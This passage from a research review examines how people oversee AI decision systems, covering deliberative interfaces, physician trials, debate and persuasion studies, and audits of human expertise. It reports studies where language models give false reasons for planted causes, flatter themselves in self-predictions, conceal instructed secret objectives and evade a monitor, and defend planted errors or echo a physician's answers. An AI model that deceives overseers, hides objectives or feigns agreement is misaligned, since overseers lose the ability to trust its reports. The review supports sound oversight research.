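Results are mixed on whether the approach helps. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people given weights of evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the system than people given recommendations, though they underrelied on it slightly more. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged only superficially with the pros and cons. The tailored chat in the loan experiment, which started from the participant's own reasons, did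 not reduce overreliance.

The system's accuracy may account for some of the disagreement. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into three categories. People could do this with about 80% accuracy unaided. Participants answered, received one of three kinds of help, and answered again. A "recommender" gave the system's choice and highlighted the words behind it. An "analyser" highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as likely, without choosing between them. A "devil's advocate" highlighted only words that counted against the participant's answer. The system was right on either 90% or 65% of the items, and participants knew its general accuracy.

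With the 90% system, the recommender led to higher final accuracy than either alternative. With the 65% system, the analyser did best, though its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate. One would expect this pattern, because withholding a recommendation deprives the person of useful information if the system is better at the task than she is, and protects her if it is worse. The groups were small (around 23 people each), and the 90% system made only two errors in 20 items, so the overreliance rates for that system are based on very few decisions.

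The researchers suggest that the system switch roles by case, giving a recommendation when its confidence is high and an analysis when it is low. That would work only if the system's confidence predicts its errors well.

### Objections and questions

The devil's advocate in the news experiment objected to every answer, including those the system agreed with. It reduced overreliance compared with the analyser when the system was accurate, and compared with the recommender when the system wasn't. But it also increased underreliance, and participants were reluctant to keep using it at either level of accuracy.

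If an objection appears in every case, its appearance is not evidence that the answer is wrong. The objection helps only if the person can tell good objections from bad ones, and someone who is usually right has to be quite good at this. For example, a person who gets 80% of two-option cases right has four right answers she could spoil for every wrong one she could correct. Objections therefore improve her results only if they make her more than four times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

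A gentler method is to turn the explanation into a question. The system might ask the loan officer, "If someone's income fell during leave, does that mean it will stay low?" Danry and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of question, which Ma and colleagues report helped people recognise flawed statements.

A later comparison of response styles, *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), was less favourable. People used an AI system to help them judge whether claims were true. Socratic questioning, in which the system replied with questions, was among the slowest styles, brought no significant gain in accuracy and was unpopular. A style called Oracle was the most accurate. The difference may lie in the task. A question can be enough of a hint for a reader to find a gap in an argument by thinking about it, but it only delays the answer if she lacks a fact.

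The system can also anticipate the person's view without asking for it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes explanations that show how the system's reasoning differs from a likely human answer to the same problem. Compared with explanations of the system's reasoning alone, these improved people's skill at the task without reducing accuracy. This could matter a good deal in oversight, since an overseer who knows the task better is more likely to catch the next error.

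### How Deliberative AI handles a disagreement

In all of these designs, only the person can change her mind. Ma and colleagues built a system, Deliberative AI, that also revises its opinion in response to her arguments. They tested it on predicting whether a US university would admit an applicant to graduate school. A simple linear model makes the prediction, and a language model (GPT-3.5) handles the conversation.

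The person first uses sliders to estimate how many percentage points each factor in the application, such as test scores, grades and recommendation letters, adds to or takes from the applicant's chance of admission. The interface adds up these estimates to get her overall prediction. Once she submits them, she sees the model's SHAP values, converted to the same scale.

The program then looks for conflicts, which Ma and colleagues define as differences of at least 15 points. Suppose the model counts the applicant's grades as +13 and the person counts them as −5. The program points out this 18-point gap and invites the person to defend her figure or question the model's. She can also raise any other factor.

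When the user types an argument, the language model sorts it into one of six types, and the system then retrieves relevant evidence. For instance, if she argues that a grade average of 3.16 isn't bad, the system treats this as a claim about how the applicant compares with others and calculates where 3.16 falls among all applicants. The language model then writes a reply, which it is instructed to keep consistent with the result and the model's position.

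Five of the six types of argument lead to a calculation. The sixth covers arguments from experience or personal belief, such as the view that a statement of purpose deserves extra weight because it is the applicant's only chance to speak for herself. About a third of the 226 statements the team collected in a pilot were of this type. Overseers are also most likely to know something that the data don't contain when they make this type of argument.

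Finally, the system updates its opinion on the factor:

new opinion = [(1 − *U*) × system's opinion + *S* × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the system's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. The language model determines *S* by scoring the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. If *U* = 0.4 and *S* = 0.6, then 1 − *U* is also 0.6 and the two opinions get equal weight. The system's opinion of the grades moves from +13 to the midpoint, +4. Its overall prediction falls by the same nine points, which could be enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection. Other values give other compromises:

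| *U* | *S* | Weight on the person's opinion | System's new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25% | +8.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 50% | +4 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | +4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 75% | −0.5 |

The formula has some odd consequences. The system can only move towards the person's opinion or stay where it is, so even a terrible argument never makes it more confident of its own view. A system with no uncertainty still moves halfway towards the person's opinion when the argument gets a perfect score. Because each update starts from the current opinions, a second argument of the same strength moves the system again, even if it adds nothing new. In the example, the second argument moves it from +4 to −0.5.

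The score also measures how well the person argues, so a clear and logical argument from a false premise could score highly. If the system then shifts toward her view, she may take this as independent support, although the system has only averaged her opinion into its own. Of the 48 people who used Deliberative AI in the main experiment, 13 were unsure why or how it changed its opinions, and one suspected, largely correctly, that it was simply programmed to respond to his judgements.

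### Deliberating about admissions

The 153 participants had all been admitted to a graduate programme, but none worked in admissions. Each judged four applicants. One group worked alone. A second gave a prediction, saw the model's recommendation with a static explanation and then decided. The third used Deliberative AI. Ma and colleagues picked difficult cases, on which the model was right only about half the time, compared with 80% on its full test set.

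| | Deliberative AI | Static explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.598 | 0.524 |
| Overreliance | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Underreliance | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

All of these differences were significant except the one in underreliance. However, the Deliberative AI group was not significantly more accurate than the people working alone, who took a median of 23 seconds per decision.

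When a model is right half the time, accepting everything and refusing everything both give 50% accuracy, so a change in compliance alone can't explain the gain over static explanations. People who ignore the model keep their own unaided accuracy, which could explain the gain, and participants using Deliberative AI seem to have come close to doing this. Ma and colleagues measured how far each participant's prediction moved towards the model's, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete adoption). The median was 0.085 with Deliberative AI and 0.538 with static explanations. Deliberation seems mainly to have protected people from bad advice. They would have needed to do better than people without the model to show that they had also gained something from it.

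Cognitive forcing can't explain the difference between the two groups, because both answered first. But the Deliberative AI group also rated every factor separately, saw where they differed from the model, received statistics from the data, saw the system move toward their view and spent seven times as long on each case. The experiment can't show which of these mattered, or whether the conversation did. Adding a group that rated every factor and saw the comparison, but had no chat, would help separate the effect of the conversation from the rest.

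The result might not carry over to a better model either. If overreliance and underreliance stayed at the rates in the table, Deliberative AI would lose its advantage over static explanations once the model's accuracy reached about 86%. Ma and colleagues say they don't know what would happen with an accurate model.

The conversations had another benefit. The model gave applicants 11 points for being from the US and took away four for being from Asia, and 15 of the 48 participants noticed the bias. One asked why an applicant's country should matter at all. Someone should report this fault to the model's maintainers, whatever happens to the four applicants. The people with static explanations could see the same contributions but had no chat in which to object, so the experiment doesn't establish whether discussion made the bias easier to notice.

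### A second opinion for physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a related design with professionals and a much stronger system. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with a physician's, an idea that goes back to 1980s medical programs that critiqued a doctor's plan. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale, so the percentages below are average scores, not shares of correct diagnoses.

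In the second-opinion group, physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, which gave its own analysis and a table showing who had suggested each diagnosis, with a short critique of each. In the first-opinion group, physicians pasted in the case at the start and could use the system's analysis while forming their own. Both groups could then discuss the case freely with the system before submitting a final answer.

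| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Never used the free dialogue | 3 | 14 |
| Average time per case | 10.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Both scores were significantly higher than the 75% for conventional resources alone. That baseline is the score for the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of this group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

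The trial had no group that received an AI answer without the comparison and critique, so it can't show what these added. All 14 physicians in the second-opinion group who skipped the dialogue still changed their answers after reading the AI's output. In 10% of that group's cases, the system failed to display the comparison.

Without such a group, Everett and colleagues compare their results with an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), which used the same cases and scoring. In that trial, physicians with access to an ordinary chatbot did not do significantly better than physicians without one. Everett and colleagues credit the difference between the trials to their collaborative design, but participants' experience with AI could also explain it, since 32% had never used generative AI in the earlier trial, compared with 8% in the later one. Another possible reason is that the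 later trial required every physician to paste in the whole case, so even those who wouldn't have known what to ask got a full analysis.

Physicians with AI did not outscore the AI alone. The AI's score is 90% in the published abstract but 87% in the results section, and the 2025 preprint has the same discrepancy. The 90% is probably a rounded median, since the discussion section gives a median of 89.5%. If so, 87% is the figure to compare with the other averages. It is based on only 30 AI responses.

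### When the system follows the physician

GPT-4's instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in the second-opinion group it had already received those answers, and they seem to have influenced its analysis. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. In the second-opinion group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the AI had not seen any physician's answers, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

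Agreement is less informative when the system copies the user's answer. Suppose a physician and a system are each right in 80% of two-option cases and make their errors independently. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the system instead copies the physician's answer in half of all cases, that figure falls to 86%. The system also disagrees with her half as often, in 16% of cases instead of 32%, so she gets fewer prompts to reconsider.

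Telling the model to be independent did not prevent this, but changing the order of operations should. The program can have the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, store the analysis and show it only after she has committed to her answer. Deliberative AI avoids the problem at first, because its initial opinions come from a predictive model that never receives the person's ratings, but it introduces a similar problem later, when the formula moves those opinions towards the person's.

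### Who should answer first

The overall scores in the physicians' trial don't settle whether to show the AI's analysis first. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This supports showing the AI's analysis first, at least when the AI is better than the physician. Anchoring on the AI's answer improves the average score when the answer is good, but it also makes a bad answer harder for the physician to catch. Average scores don't show how often physicians missed bad answers.

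Other research also leaves unresolved whether the person or the system should give an opinion first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied the order of opinions with veterinary radiologists, and Everett and colleagues cite it as evidence that clinicians anchor on AI results they see first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when person and system handled a case one after the other. This favours considering both views together but doesn't show which should be formed first.

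A more recent trial tested an answer-first design without any conversation. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them nephrologists. Doctors in the AI group named up to three diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their list. The final list included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. This gain of 20 percentage points without discussion strengthens the suspicion that the physicians in the earlier trial benefited mostly from the AI's answer and less from discussing it.

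Most of the remaining errors in the kidney trial came from doctors rejecting correct suggestions. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, the doctor reached the right diagnosis in only 85 of 178 cases. Attachment to a first answer may be one reason, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no group that saw the AI's suggestion first. Incorrect suggestions did little damage, changing only one of 69 right first answers to a wrong one. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk for a doctor who receives wrong advice is probably higher than one in 69.

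In the AI group, doctors' first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI, even though Bentegeac and colleagues had assigned the groups at random. The AI group had less experience (a median of 10 years, against 15), which may explain some of the gap. But doctors who know that help is coming may also try less hard. If so, requiring a first answer produces a hasty one, which is a weak defence against anchoring and a poor measure of what the person could do alone. The baseline in the trial by Everett and colleagues also consists of first answers of this kind, though its 75% is close to the median of 74% for physicians without AI in the earlier trial.

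These trials gave physicians written cases that already contained the relevant facts. The benefits are less clear in real clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better clinical decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence and found that clinicians using AI did not always outperform the AI alone.

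The best order may vary from case to case. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to choose it by estimating whether the person or the system was more likely to be right. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. A program inferred each participant's decision rules from a few practice cases and let the participant correct them. For each new case, it applied these rules to similar cases with known answers and calculated how often they were right. One version of the interface used this estimate to choose the workflow. When the system seemed more likely to be right, the interface used anchoring to encourage reliance on the system's recommendation. Otherwise, it used cognitive forcing to make the participant think independently.

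In an experiment with 293 people, this version and two others that used the same estimates led to more appropriate trust than showing the system's confidence alone, especially when the system was wrong. They also improved accuracy. The method needs many similar cases with known outcomes. A bank has these only for applicants it approved, because it never finds out whether those it declined would have repaid.

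## Questioning a language model the overseer cannot check

Physicians who read a written case can compare the system's answer with the facts in the case. Many overseers have less information than the system does. Suppose the bank gives its loan officer a language model that reads an applicant's whole file, including three years of bank statements, and recommends a decision. The officer has ten minutes and can't read the statements herself. She can ask whatever she likes, but the language model that made the recommendation also writes the replies, whereas TalkToModel used a separate program that worked out the answers by re-running the predictive model.

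Questioning the model will help the overseer only if its replies are usually true, or if she can tell which ones are false without reading the statements.

### Planting a cause and asking about it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace. A trace, or an explanation given afterwards, is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains.

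One method is to plant a hint and check whether the model's explanations mention it. A researcher might add a note to the loan file saying that a senior colleague expects the bank to decline, then run the model 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the model recommends declining 80 times with the note and 20 times without it, about 60 of the 80 refusals depend on the note, and at least that many explanations should mention it. If nearly all of them cite only the applicant's debts, they may sound sensible, but they leave out the main cause.

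Other tests edit the reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a step is turned into nonsense, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* used no hints or edits and still found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

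In the test closest to an overseer's situation, researchers planted a cause for a model's output and then asked the model about that output directly. For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 requests for lists in which three open models almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning trace, worded as the model's own thought, that gave a reason to leave the item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, while others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The model continued from the inserted sentence and produced its list, and the researchers asked why Einstein wasn't on it.

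| Model | Left the item out (extreme reason) | Disclosed the reason | Left the item out (plausible reason) | Disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 5% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 18% | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 1% | 86% | 14% |

Without an inserted sentence, the models left the item out less than 1% of the time, so the sentence caused the omissions. When asked about the omissions, the models usually gave some other respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

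The rates for plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every list, even when the list contained the item and there was no omission to explain. If none of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists that contained the item, it disclosed the plausible reason in about 63% of the cases where the reason had an effect. The same correction leaves every rate for extreme reasons below 20%. The models may also treat a researcher's sentence differently from reasoning they produced themselves.

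In this experiment, the trace revealed the real cause, but the model usually gave a false one when asked. An overseer who can see the trace should therefore read it before asking the model for an explanation. She often can't see it, because the developers of many closed models don't publish their traces, which is why Hao and colleagues left such models out. A trace can also omit a cause. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor when its reasoning leaves out key factors.

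### Asking a model what it would have done

The officer may also ask whether the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had stayed at €40,000. The reply is a prediction of the model's own behaviour, and models are poor at such predictions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 model versions behaved in nine evaluations, then asked each model to predict the results. One evaluation recorded, for each subject in a multiple-choice exam, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. A model that can predict its own behaviour should at least be able to identify the subjects in which it does this most often.

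The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answers about itself draw on information specific to that model, they should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general do. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
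|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The models could roughly predict how AI systems behave, but they were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. The largest models were no better at this. The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was more flattering answers. For harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

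The form of the question also mattered. The correlation rose to 0.22 when models had to choose which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, even though they were given no further information, perhaps because a comparison doesn't require a model to quantify its own misconduct.

Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions about kinds of situation, but the officer's question concerns one file. In any case, as with a predictive model, she does better to change the income in the file and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. She should use the real file, because when the researchers measured models on newly written scenarios that resembled the original ones, the results predicted the original behaviour only weakly (0.14).

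### Detecting a planted concept

A model that makes poor predictions may still have some access to its own internal state. Lindsey (2026) tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the state directly. To inject the concept of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during another conversation, which injected the concept without adding any text, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

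Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength. In the capitals example, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything it could have inferred one from. Such tests need control trials with no injection, since a model that always answered yes would otherwise get a perfect score. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, says that half of the trials are controls.

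Another of Lindsey's experiments is less reassuring for an overseer. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the reply, the model said it had intended the word. It apparently drew on its earlier activations to answer, which is a form of introspection, but the answer was still false because Lindsey had inserted the word.

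Lindsey stresses that models still fail most of the time and that they may invent the details they add to a correct report. Noticing a planted word is also much simpler than knowing which of several hundred bank transactions made the difference in a decision. The experiments show that a model's report about its internal state can be true, but they don't give the officer a way to tell whether the report in front of her is true.

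### Training a model to confess

A model may also have the information she wants and withhold it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to change this by training GPT-4.1 on a small set of 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 factual questions. The assistant answers correctly in one conversation of each pair and wrongly in the other. In both, it replies truthfully when the user asks whether its answer was right.

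They then gave the model long tasks whose instructions contained an ordinary objective, a hidden one that the user would not want, and an order to keep the hidden one confidential. After each task, the researchers questioned the model and scored its answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective and scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98, although its training had involved only factual mistakes. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

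Li and colleagues learned the most from the model when they started with a multiple-choice question and moved gradually to open ones. When they opened with "What is your secret objective?", the model more often denied having one. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives were unwelcome but not obviously harmful. An interface could offer overseers a tested sequence of questions, which would probably help them more than an empty text box.

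Training did not make the model less likely to pursue the hidden objective or to escape an automated monitor, so the confession is useful only if somebody asks for it. False confessions could also be a problem where real misconduct is rare. The trained model falsely confessed to a hidden objective in up to 1% of cases. If one run in 1,000 had such an objective, a 1% rate would produce about ten false confessions for every true one.

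A more basic limitation is that the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text it could read. A tendency learned in training is not written anywhere in the conversation. Models predict their own behaviour poorly, so success with written instructions is weak evidence that the same training would lead a model to report such a tendency.

### A judge without the source text

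A skilled questioner might be able to detect a system's false replies. Researchers study this by giving a model a text that the judge can't see and asking the judge a question about it. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them.

If the consultant argues for the right answer in only half of the cases, the judge doesn't become more accurate by simply agreeing with it more often. If it were usually right, it could raise her accuracy just by being persuasive.

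In a debate, two copies of the same model argue opposing sides before a judge, and both have access to the text. If one leaves out an awkward passage, the other can point to it. Any general skill at persuasion should roughly cancel out, so the method depends on whether the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

Most of the founding studies are now several model generations old. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues studied people chatting with an unreliable assistant, and Parrish and colleagues found that a single exchange of arguments did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) reported a more hopeful result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Khan and colleagues (2024) concluded that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak language models judge stronger ones.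 In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) summarize the evidence from Michael and Parrish as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. This makes sense, because a judge who has the text can look up the answer.

Comparing consultancy with debate measures what the opponent adds, but it can't measure what the judge's own questions add, even if she can ask them in both formats. Measuring the effect of questions would require two groups of judges facing the same consultant on the same side. Only one group would be allowed to ask questions, while the other would read a statement of equal length. Without this second group, a good result could mean only that the consultant's opening argument was informative.

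### Evidence without a verdict

More recent work has focused on what an AI assistant should show a person who is checking a claim. Jain and colleagues, then mostly at Google DeepMind, asked people whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Their assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

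The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the assistant on 60.5%. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the assistant raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing the search results and quotations, without the reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly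 worse than those without help.

They also tried a form of debate, in which people saw two complete analyses with opposite verdicts. This neither helped nor hurt. People could not question either side and neither side rebutted the other, so the result is weak evidence about how a longer debate would work.

In a later round, with more practised participants, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full analysis with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, 91.3% overall accuracy when people with quotations handled the difficult sentences. The researchers compared this with the 89.3% from the first round, but many participants could have practised in between, and unaided people in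 the last round reached 90.3%.

Nobody in these experiments could question the assistant, but the results suggest which questions are worth asking. A loan officer who asks "Which entries in the bank statements show this?" can check the answer in a minute, whereas asking "Why do you think so?" gets her the kind of explanation that misled people when the assistant was wrong. The software should copy the entries directly from the file, as Jain and colleagues' assistant did with web pages, because a language model can misquote. Accurate quotations can still mislead if the model has picked only those that support its conclusion.

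### Fewer corrections with help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a much broader study, found that assistance reduced the number of errors people caught. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI models and potentially unsafe plans by agents. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. Rishub Jain led both this study and the fact-checking one.

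One form of help showed three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the model was confident about. Neither changed overall accuracy much.

| | No help | Three candidate answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
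| Unsafe agent plans recognised | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Without help, people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all items. With the three candidate answers, this share fell to about 7%. People made up for the loss by agreeing with the model more often when it was right, but oversight wasn't needed in those cases.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In one set of items about lying models, people who chose from the list couldn't see which candidate was the model's top answer. When that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time. With the smaller questions, people often had little left to contribute. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model had filled in 96% of the answers before anyone saw them.

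Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups may explain some of the decline. The two kinds of help also came from different models, and neither could search the web, although the benchmark models could on two of the eight data sets. But the pattern matches the loan experiment by He and colleagues, where people with a chat assistant accepted more of the model's recommendations, both right and wrong.

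### Arguments from a persuasive system

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer together with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested how persuasive AI can be in conversation. People in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

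The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered almost instantly. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

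These experiments don't measure how often an overseer would accept a wrong answer. The topics were policy questions, on which people can reasonably disagree, and the researchers told the AI to persuade. Participants had no duty to reach a correct decision and lost nothing by changing their minds. A loan officer whose job is to find mistakes may be harder to persuade, particularly if she can ask for the underlying entries.

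Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If the officer judges a reply by how informative it feels, she will probably accept a detailed defence of a wrong recommendation.

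The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This decline is of little help in oversight, where the decision immediately follows the conversation. Shorter replies might help, but the experiment limited length and speed together, so either limit could have been responsible. Participants also reported learning less from the shorter replies, and an overseer needs some of that information.

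### How people accept a wrong answer in chat

In Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, the assistant did defend wrong answers, because the researchers had planted errors in its output and instructed it to justify them if asked. With its help, 77 participants ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, grouped similar sequences by computer, and compared these patterns with how much the errors had affected each person's work.

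Participants who relied too much on the assistant copied and pasted more, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the pasted text. In the ranking task, they went back to the assistant's list for almost every item. Those who relied on the assistant less tended to read the task carefully before consulting it, and changed its text after pasting it.

Nine participants showed why asking questions is not enough. They paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and asked about the answer, but then accepted it. The assistant had been set up to defend its errors, so participants who asked about one received another justification. (An ordinary assistant might instead give in to an objection, even a mistaken one.) To find the error, participants had to check another source, such as the article or a search engine.

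The kind of help participants requested may also have mattered. One participant with low overreliance asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item could be used, then made her own ranking. Some participants with high overreliance asked for the complete ranking, discussed the points they doubted and copied the list. These are individual accounts, but they fit the finding that people check facts better with evidence than with a verdict.

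Liu and colleagues hope that software could eventually recognise such patterns and step in while a person is working. Their evidence does not yet show that this would help. The patterns come from small groups working under time pressure, and they are correlations, so participants who copied may already have been inclined to trust the assistant. A warning that slowed their copying would not necessarily make them check the answer.

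## Testing whether the overseer knows something the system does not

The loan officer who remembered the parental leave knew a fact that the bank's model lacked. A bank may keep its officers because it expects them to know such facts about many applicants, but it should test that expectation. Comparing the officers' accuracy with the model's can't settle whether the expectation is right.

### An inaccurate expert with useful information

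Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show why with an invented forecasting task. The outcome, Y, is the sum of two quantities and some random noise:

Y = X + U + noise

An algorithm sees only X, so the best it can do is predict that Y will equal X. A human expert sees both X and U but uses them crudely. She notices only whether each is positive or negative, counts +1 or −1 accordingly, and adds a random error of her own:

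expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + error

In the simulation, X is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, U is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the noise and the expert's error each have a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) is 1.33. The expert's is 2.67, or 1.92 after the best possible linear rescaling of her predictions. Although accuracy alone would favor replacing her with the algorithm, her predictions reflect U, which no algorithm trained on X can recover. A suitably weighted sum of X and her prediction would have an error of about 1.22, lower than the algorithm's.

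Suppose a second expert ignores U and predicts sign(X) plus the same kind of error. Her mean squared error is also 2.67, because with these numbers a crude guess at U adds exactly as much error as leaving U out. The two experts are equally accurate, but only the first has information that the system lacks.

Even if the expert did better than the algorithm, that wouldn't prove she had information it lacked. She might do better only because its developers trained it badly, in which case a better algorithm could match her using the same data.

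### Swapping predictions between matched cases

Alur and colleagues test whether the expert's prediction helps predict the outcome for someone who already knows X. Their null hypothesis is that it doesn't, written Y ⫫ Ŷ | X, which means that the outcome Y and the expert's prediction Ŷ are independent given X. If this holds in the bank's case, the officer's predictions don't help predict who repays among applicants with identical entries.

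If the hypothesis is true, her predictions for two applicants with identical entries are interchangeable. The test, called ExpertTest, checks whether they are:

1. Pair up past cases whose entries are as similar as possible, using each case at most once.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases, such as the number of wrong predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Leave the entries and outcomes alone, and calculate the loss again.
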